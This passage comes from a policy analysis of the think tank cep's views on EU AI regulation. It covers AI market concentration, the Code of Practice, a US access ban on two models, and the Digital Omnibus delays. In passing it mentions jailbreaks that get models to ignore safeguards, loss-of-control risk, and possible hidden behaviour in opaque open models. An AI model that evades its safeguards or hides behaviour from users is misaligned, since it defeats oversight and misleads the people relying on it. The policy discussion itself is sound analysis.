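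Choi and colleagues also found that premature release becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. This complicates Küsters's recommendation of open models as a remedy for concentration, because many new competitors building on the same few open models would have similar technologies.

The number of developers also matters when a single failure is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose four developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing one per year. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. If there are instead twenty developers, each a quarter as likely to cause one (0.5%), the chance is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or nearly 10%. The figures are invented, but they show that each firm must become much safer just to offset the larger number of firms. Supervisors would also have to inspect twenty developers instead of four.

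Having more suppliers helps with the failures that Küsters described in 2022. If every bank relies on one model, the whole system shares its blind spots, and using different models would spread that risk. Küsters and Vöpel made this point about financial crashes, and it is the best-supported part of their argument. It does not apply to a model that helps someone build a weapon, because one careless provider among many is enough to make that help available.

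Küsters comes closest to a reply when he claims that the prospect of winning the whole market drives the race. Among many small firms, none could hope to win it, so none would have a reason to rush. That is plausible, but the high training costs that he and Vöpel described make such a market unlikely for the most capable models. Competition policy might turn four leading developers into eight, which would still be an oligopoly. The evidence so far also gives his argument little support. Küsters and Kullas found far more rivalry between model developers in 2026 than they had expected, yet wrote in the same assessment that the race at the frontier "continues".

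Some AI safety campaign groups share part of his view. Future of Life Institute's *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), a response to the same Commission consultation that Küsters and Kullas answered, also links the dominance of large technology companies to systemic risks. The institute is concerned partly about these companies' influence over regulation, a danger that remains even if competition does not slow the race.

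### The Code of Practice

cep had a chance to apply these ideas when it took part in the drafting of the Code of Practice. It belonged to Working Group 2, which dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risk. In comments on the first draft, published on 28 November 2024, Küsters (2024), in *Towards Robust AI Governance in Europe*, called the draft a solid basis and asked for changes in both directions. He wanted simpler guidance with practical examples, and no excessive reporting for open-source developers. But he also wanted the list of risks to include cascading and spillover effects, providers to assess risks over a model's whole life, and rules to prevent information bias.

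Küsters was harsher about the third draft. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* (March 2025), he warned that the Code might do little more than record what large American companies already did. The drafters had weakened the list of risks, restricted external audits and replaced regular reassessments with occasional ones. He argued that fewer external audits favoured dominant companies, which can more easily audit themselves. He also wanted a threshold so that small firms would know when adapting someone else's model would make them liable as its provider.

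The final Code of July 2025 met several of these requests, at least in part:

- **Simpler compliance.** Companies that sign the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.
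- **Open source.** The relief comes mainly from the Act, which exempts most open models from its documentation duties. Open models with systemic risk get no such exemption.
- **Cascading effects.** The Code includes them among the characteristics that can make a risk systemic, but does not treat them as a separate risk that every provider must assess.
- **Assessment over a model's life.** Providers must keep assessing risks after release and, as a rule, update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months.
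- **External evaluation.** Providers need independent evaluators, with exceptions, for instance if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe.
- **Information bias.** The Code names four risks that every provider of a model with systemic risk must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation covers deliberate attempts to distort people's beliefs. An unintended political slant, the main worry in *The Algorithmic Hand*, does not clearly fall under it.

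Small firms got their threshold from separate Commission guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a model it adapts if adapting it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Few small firms will come near that. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said providers had also "obtained important concessions" and had no excuse not to uphold the Code, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI Code of Practice*.

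### Dependence on foreign models

No Code could address one danger of relying on a few providers, which is that a government can cut off access to their models. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI developer Anthropic to block foreigners' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably filter users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

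Küsters, in *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, called the technical justification for the ban "flimsy". The government had cited jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, but every leading model is vulnerable to them. He also mentioned an unconfirmed report that a group linked to the Chinese government had had access to Mythos 5, which would give the ban a stronger basis. He expected a quick reversal, and the models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Küsters thought the precedent would matter even after a reversal, because Washington had shown that it could cut off allies overnight.

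The episode also shows that concentration has a safety advantage. If a model really is dangerous, a government can stop it with one order to one company, whereas nobody can recall an open model after thousands of people have downloaded it. Europe's difficulty is that a foreign government has this power.

Küsters feared that European companies and authorities would turn to Chinese open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Users can run these on their own machines, beyond the reach of export bans, but he warned of opaque training, built-in censorship and possible hidden behaviour. In his earlier example, DeepSeek's model answered more openly on a laptop than in the company's app, so the censorship seems less uniform. Hidden behaviour is the more serious worry, because users cannot easily detect it from a model's answers. He concluded that Europe should give up on complete self-sufficiency and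 develop credible alternatives, including its own open models.

That requires computing power, and the EU has only about 5% of the world's AI capacity, compared with nearly 75% in the United States, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ*. In a 2026 paper on this gap, cep proposed that Finland host large data centres, because it has cheap, low-emission electricity and fast grid connections, and that German industry supply the demand. Customers would jointly commit to buying capacity for several years, which would make the centres financially viable. cep also called for binding deadlines for planning permission and grid connections.

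Deadlines of this kind fit ordoliberal principles well, since they improve conditions for every builder without favouring one. Purchase commitments also fit if private companies make them at their own risk, but become subsidies if governments guarantee them. The Commission has gone further and is investing €30 billion in computing capacity, according to Kuiper's *To compute or not to compute?* (2026). In *Compute für alle*, Grimm objects that the EU's planned facilities are 50 times smaller than those planned abroad, and wants national governments to make building easier instead.

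Küsters has openly supported industrial policy, a departure from ordoliberalism. In *The Algorithmic Hand* he called for "targeted industrial policy investments" in the EuroStack, a plan for European chips, cloud services and AI models. He tried to limit the departure by arguing that regulators should first secure the basic conditions of fair competition, and only then use instruments that speed things up or favour domestic companies. In 2026 he and Kullas again wrote that Europe needed industrial policy alongside competition enforcement. Public money for open models that any company may use would be easier for an ordoliberal to defend than support for one European champion.

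In a 2024 analysis, Küsters and Vöpel reasoned that a country without leading AI companies gains from strict rules, because foreigners bear most of the cost, while a country with such companies is tempted to go easy on them. They saw this temptation in the negotiations on the AI Act, when France and Germany did not want to hinder Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. By this reasoning, if Europe builds strong providers of its own, its governments will have more reason to relax the rules that Küsters wants them to enforce. They saw international agreements as the solution, since each country's best response to lax rules elsewhere is to relax its own.

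## Overregulation, small firms and the Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing and simplifying parts of the AI Act. The usual argument for such relief is that the EU overregulates, but people use that word for three different complaints, each with its own remedy. If a small firm that sells software for ranking job applicants has too many duties, lawmakers should remove some. If the firm cannot tell which duties apply, or two laws place conflicting demands on it, lawmakers should rewrite the text. If the rules describe software that is no longer sold, lawmakers should revise them more often.

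### Which complaint cep makes

cep complains of too many duties mainly when it writes about other laws. Küsters, Eckhardt and Vöpel (2026), in *A Comment on the EU Digital Fitness Check*, responded to the Commission's review of how well EU digital laws work together. They wanted lawmakers to reconsider the main parts of the Data Act, which obliges companies to share data from connected products, because they saw no evidence of the widespread market failure that would justify it. They asked for no comparable cut to the AI Act.

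On the AI Act, cep has complained more often that firms cannot tell what the law requires. Harta and Kullas made this complaint about the definition of AI in 2021, and Küsters and colleagues broadened it in 2026. They argued that the burden on companies comes from ambiguous definitions, conflicting rules that end in litigation, and concepts that lawmakers borrow from other fields of law, and that it does not always grow with the number of laws. They therefore saw little value in "one in, one out", the principle that the EU should drop a burden for each one it adds. Under that principle, ten clear duties count as a greater burden than one vague duty, even though the vague duty may cost firms more in lawyers' fees.

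Lawyers who advise AI providers report the same difficulty. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) wrote in September that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems had left several key issues unresolved, including where traditional software ends and AI begins. A provider whose hiring tool uses a large language model can be almost certain that the Act applies, but a provider whose tool scores applicants with a simple statistical technique cannot.

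cep's best example of conflicting laws comes from outside the AI Act. The Digital Markets Act makes the largest platforms open technical interfaces to other companies, while the Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers build security into their products. A company that opens part of its operating system to comply with one law may create a weakness that the other tells it to avoid. Küsters and colleagues wanted regulators to decide openly and in advance which aim should prevail. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute, also links legal uncertainty to the way EU digital laws pile up.

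### Rules that keep pace with the technology

The Commission drafted the AI Act before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. FCCR (2026), a research centre at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, calls this initial failure to foresee large language models a prime example of EU rules lagging behind technology.

Küsters (2024), in *Anticipating AI Instead of Preventing It*, had looked for a remedy shortly before the European elections of that year. He argued that the EU could not predict or prevent every disruption, so its institutions should become quicker to adapt. He made six proposals:

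1. Public authorities should use AI themselves, and EU procurement law should require open-source software.
2. The Commission should draw more on citizens' forums, consumer groups and start-ups, and private parties should find it easier to enforce digital laws in court.
3. Its departments should cooperate, unlike the competition and industry directorates under Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton.
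4. Authorities should publish more data and disclose how they use algorithms.
5. The EU should support technologies that spread economic power, such as small language models and 3D printing.
6. Lawmakers should test digital rules for a short, fixed period and then revise them.

Most of these proposals concern how public bodies work, and none would remove a specific duty from the AI Act. The fifth is hard to reconcile with ordoliberalism, since Küsters rejected subsidies that pick winners but named the technologies he thought deserved support.

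The sixth bears most directly on the complaint about speed. Küsters took up an American idea, the Policy Product Trial, in which regulators and technology companies test together how best to put a rule into practice. He compared it to the way programmers repeatedly test software and correct its faults. Suppose an authority wants providers of hiring software to document their training data. It could try two versions of a documentation form with twenty volunteers for six months, then compare what each version cost and how many faults inspectors found with it. Such a trial would test the rule itself, whereas the AI Act's regulatory sandboxes let companies test their systems against the rules under an authority's supervision.

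Firms also want stable rules. A provider that takes two years to build a product must know which requirements will apply when it goes on sale, and every revision can make finished paperwork useless. cep has made this argument too. In 2026 Küsters and colleagues called regulatory stability "a major prerequisite for investment and innovation activities" and asked for "time-consistent" rules.

The two demands are compatible up to a point. A trial with volunteers and a fixed end date doesn't change anyone else's duties, and it could prevent a bad rule from binding the whole market. They conflict if each trial leads to another change in the law. Lawmakers could keep the duties stable and change only the technical details, but the AI Act already does this through technical standards, which arrived late.

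Küsters conceded that trials need planning, money and expertise that the EU did not seem to have. The AI Office was to start with €46.5 million, less than half of what Britain planned to spend on its AI officials, and the Commission had initially assigned about 80 people to enforce the Digital Markets Act. He hoped that AI tools would relieve some of the shortage, but an authority that lacks the staff to enforce a rule will also struggle to run trials comparing two versions of it.

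### The digital trilemma

Even if the EU made laws faster, it would still have to decide what they should aim for. Küsters and Cecilia Emma Sottilotta, a political scientist at the University of Perugia, argued in *Trade-Offs and Risks in EU Digital Policy* that Europe faces a "digital trilemma" between competitiveness, security and fundamental rights. cep published the study in January 2025, and a version appeared in the journal *European Policy Analysis* that October.

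The French edition, *Comment l'Europe peut-elle s'orienter sur la corde raide de la réglementation* (2025), defines each aim. Competitiveness is the ability of EU companies to innovate and grow in the global digital market. The Commission hoped to promote this with plans such as its "Apply AI" initiative. Security covers critical infrastructure, data and Europe's freedom to choose its own policies. Fundamental rights include privacy, free expression and equal participation in digital society.

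Küsters and Sottilotta took the term from international economics. A country cannot combine a fixed exchange rate, free movement of capital and its own monetary policy. If its central bank cuts interest rates below those abroad, investors move their money out, the currency comes under pressure, and the bank must either raise rates again or give up the fixed exchange rate. Küsters and Sottilotta did not claim such a strict impossibility, only that a government which pushes hard for one aim tends to strain at least one of the others. They acknowledged that "a triangle with several two-way trade-offs" would be a more accurate description. In their view, American technological leadership tightens the constraint because Europe must take into account competitors who chose a different balance.

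This makes the trilemma a useful checklist for lawmakers but a poor basis for predictions, because it does not indicate how large any conflict will be. Some of the remedies also suggest that the aims themselves do not always conflict. Küsters thought that clearer procedures for transferring data abroad and more regulatory sandboxes could free up innovation without endangering data protection. If so, bad procedures had been holding companies back, rather than data protection itself. For AI, where the study saw a conflict between high ethical standards and competitiveness, he recommended that the EU focus more on global forums to stay connected to international innovation networks.

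### Advice for a small firm

In September 2025, Küsters and Ben Waber, a specialist in workplace analytics, wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that people underrate the AI Act's measures for SMEs. A longer cep paper, *SMEs Worldwide Must Prepare Now for Europe’s New Ambitious AI Regulation* (Küsters, 2025), followed on 2 October and advised small firms to plan early, cooperate and apply for EU funding. Küsters also argued that examining training data for bias, as the Act requires, would serve both rights and competitiveness, leading to more accurate products and a better reputation.

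The Act's relief for small firms includes simpler technical documentation, priority access to sandboxes and a lower ceiling on fines. In its summary of the paper, cep left out the lower ceiling.

Under the advice, a twelve-person company that sells software for ranking CVs would first have to establish its role. Tacke and Stoll work through this question for a similar recruiting app in *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Recruitingprozess*. Since the company develops and sells the tool, it is the provider and has most of the duties.

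The company then checks its data, which come from its customers' past hiring decisions. It runs comparable applications from 100 men and 100 women through the tool, which shortlists 30 of the men but only 15 of the women. The developers find that it marks people down for career breaks, which predict little about job performance. Once they correct this, employers see good candidates they would have missed. The numbers are invented, but Küsters had this kind of improvement in mind.

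The argument depends on the career-break penalty being a mistake. A customer who judges the tool by how closely it reproduces their own past choices may find the corrected version worse. If bias checks always paid for themselves, sensible firms would carry them out without a law. A better argument for the duty is that buyers often cannot judge an AI product, as Küsters and Vöpel had acknowledged, and a check that every provider must complete can give them some assurance. However, much of the required documentation helps inspectors but does little to improve the product.

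Such costs burden small firms more because the work does not shrink in proportion to sales. If complying costs €60,000, a provider with 30 customers must recover €2,000 from each, while one with 3,000 customers must recover only €20. Simpler forms reduce both amounts, but the smaller provider must still recover 100 times as much per customer. Small providers can narrow this difference by cooperating, as Küsters advises, for instance if ten of them pay jointly for one set of bias tests. EU funding also helps small firms, but it shifts part of the cost to taxpayers.

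There is no full set of measured figures to replace these invented ones yet, because most duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply. The evidence is mostly forecasts and companies' own accounts, such as the interviews for Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*. Neither Küsters's promise of a competitive advantage nor the warnings of a crushing burden have therefore been tested. Many small firms will not face these compliance costs in any case. Ireland's Department of Enterprise lists transcription, marketing tools and accounting among the typical low-risk uses of AI.

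Some small firms wanted more time rather than encouragement. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* pointed out that only 15 of 45 planned technical standards had appeared by October 2025. Even on optimistic forecasts, nearly half would not be ready when the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. Without the standards, a firm could still follow Küsters's advice and clean up its data, but it could not know whether its documentation would satisfy an inspector.

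### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Seven weeks after cep published that advice, the Commission proposed to move the deadline. Its Digital Omnibus of 19 November 2025 contained one proposal for the AI Act and another for the EU's other digital laws. The AI proposal would make the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards or other support were available. It would also extend the relief for SMEs to somewhat larger companies, give providers more flexibility in monitoring their systems after sale, and replace companies' duty to promote AI literacy among staff with a task for governments and the Commission. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, a commentary by the law firm Kennedys, describes these as changes of timing and procedure that leave the substantive duties unchanged.

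Tying the start of the rules to the standards would have spared firms from having to comply before they had the means. The German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) counted this among the proposal's "meaningful steps". But firms would not have known exactly when to be ready, because the proposal set only the latest dates, and the rules could have begun earlier if the Commission decided that enough support existed. The law that Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026 has fixed dates instead. Scheja & Partners' *Digital Omnibus on the AI Regulation* gives the new date for standalone high-risk systems, and slides for a LexisNexis webinar (2026) give the others.

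| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed areas such as hiring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Regulatory sandboxes in the member states | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

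Lawmakers kept some of the Act's duties and eased others. According to LexisNexis, companies must still try to promote AI literacy but need not reach any particular level. Providers who conclude that a system in a listed area is not high-risk must still register it. The relief for SMEs now extends to companies with fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of up to €150 million.

Although meant to simplify the rules, the amendments also added a ban on AI practices involving sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of people). Harta and Kullas had objected in 2021 to bans that single out AI. According to the LexisNexis slides, general personality rights already protected people against these deepfakes. But those rights mostly help a victim against whoever made or spread the picture, while a ban in the AI Act can also stop a company from selling the tool.

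The delay gives the company with the CV software 16 more months. It also rewards firms that did nothing, since they lost nothing by waiting, while providers that prepared for August 2026 spent their money early. If companies now expect another postponement, they have less reason to prepare for December 2027, and their lack of preparation will then become an argument for postponing again. Economists call a policy time-consistent if the government that announces it will still want to carry it out when it is due to take effect.

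This revision also differed from the kind Küsters had recommended in 2024. He wanted lawmakers to try a rule and learn from the results, but they changed the timetable for the high-risk rules before any provider had to comply with them. They also gave member states another year to set up the Act's sandboxes, where authorities and small firms could have learned together.

### cep and the critics of the package

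cep appears to have published no analysis of the AI proposal. The page of its digital department listed four papers in June 2026, according to cep, and none was about the AI part of the Omnibus. It therefore has no known position on the new dates, the weaker literacy duty or the deepfake ban.

The comment on the Digital Fitness Check, published on 26 March 2026, discusses only one element of the Omnibus, a single portal where companies could report incidents under several EU laws. The Commission included the portal in its proposal on other digital laws. Küsters and colleagues objected that it would centralise reporting without changing companies' obligations. After a cyberattack, a company would log in once but still have to meet each law's requirements.

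They blamed such half-measures on pressure for quick political wins, which left too little time for comprehensive impact assessments. They were also wary of bundling many subjects into one law, because governments then trade concessions on unrelated points, and because reopening the law to correct one provision invites changes to all the others.

Küsters and colleagues found that the AI Act had not fully resolved who in a chain of companies is responsible when an AI system causes harm. They thought this gap was widest for agents, systems that act without continuous instructions from a user. If an agent searches for candidates, interviews them and wrongly rejects one, the model's developer, the software company and the employer could each blame the others. Küsters and colleagues applied Walter Eucken's liability principle, by which whoever takes a decision and profits from it must also bear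 the risk. They went too far in writing that the Act "was simply not designed to govern" such agents, since an agent that selects job applicants is still a high-risk hiring system. Their point about liability still holds, because classifying the agent does not determine which company must compensate the candidate.

They also proposed an independent European Digital Enforcement Authority, with the European Central Bank as the precedent. It would start by enforcing the EU's laws on digital markets and online platforms, and might later coordinate with the authorities for the AI Act. They thought the AI Act's split supervision made enforcement less consistent, and noted that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. An independent authority with clear rules suits ordoliberalism well, but the proposal is unusually centralist for an institute that so often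 finds the EU in breach of subsidiarity. They also wanted the Commission to use generative AI to search its laws for conflicting definitions and duties, though politicians would still have to decide which law should prevail in any conflict it could find.

Free-market critics such as Nestoras and Mantas (2025) wanted the Omnibus to go further. In *EU Digital Omnibus*, written two weeks before the Commission published its proposal, they expected a consolidation of existing rules that would reduce friction but bring "no real easing of compliance requirements". They objected that the Commission was not asking whether the rules were justified at all. They were largely right about the high-risk duties, since companies must eventually do most of what the 2024 text required, but they did not allow for how much a long postponement helps a small firm. cep made a similar complaint about the reporting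 portal and also wanted the review to question the concepts behind some laws.

*Response to the Call for Evidence for the Digital Fitness Check* (2026), by the civil rights group Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), rejects the presumption that an accumulation of rules protecting people's rights inherently undermines business. The trilemma comes close to this presumption, while Küsters's advice to SMEs is an argument against it. Liberties also regretted that the Commission had consulted the public only after proposing the Omnibus. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) welcomed simplification, but not at the expense of fundamental rights, particularly in high-risk areas.

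*Efficiency and distribution in the European Union’s digital deregulation push* (2025), from the Brussels economic think tank Bruegel, criticises the Commission for not rigorously analysing the expected effects and not being open enough about who might lose. cep similarly complained about missing impact assessments. The likely losers from the high-risk delay include people who apply for jobs before December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law still protect them, but until then the Act does not oblige providers of hiring software to check their data for bias. Liberties can therefore be right to worry about what people lose in the meantime even if, as Nestoras and Mantas argue, companies gain little in the long run.
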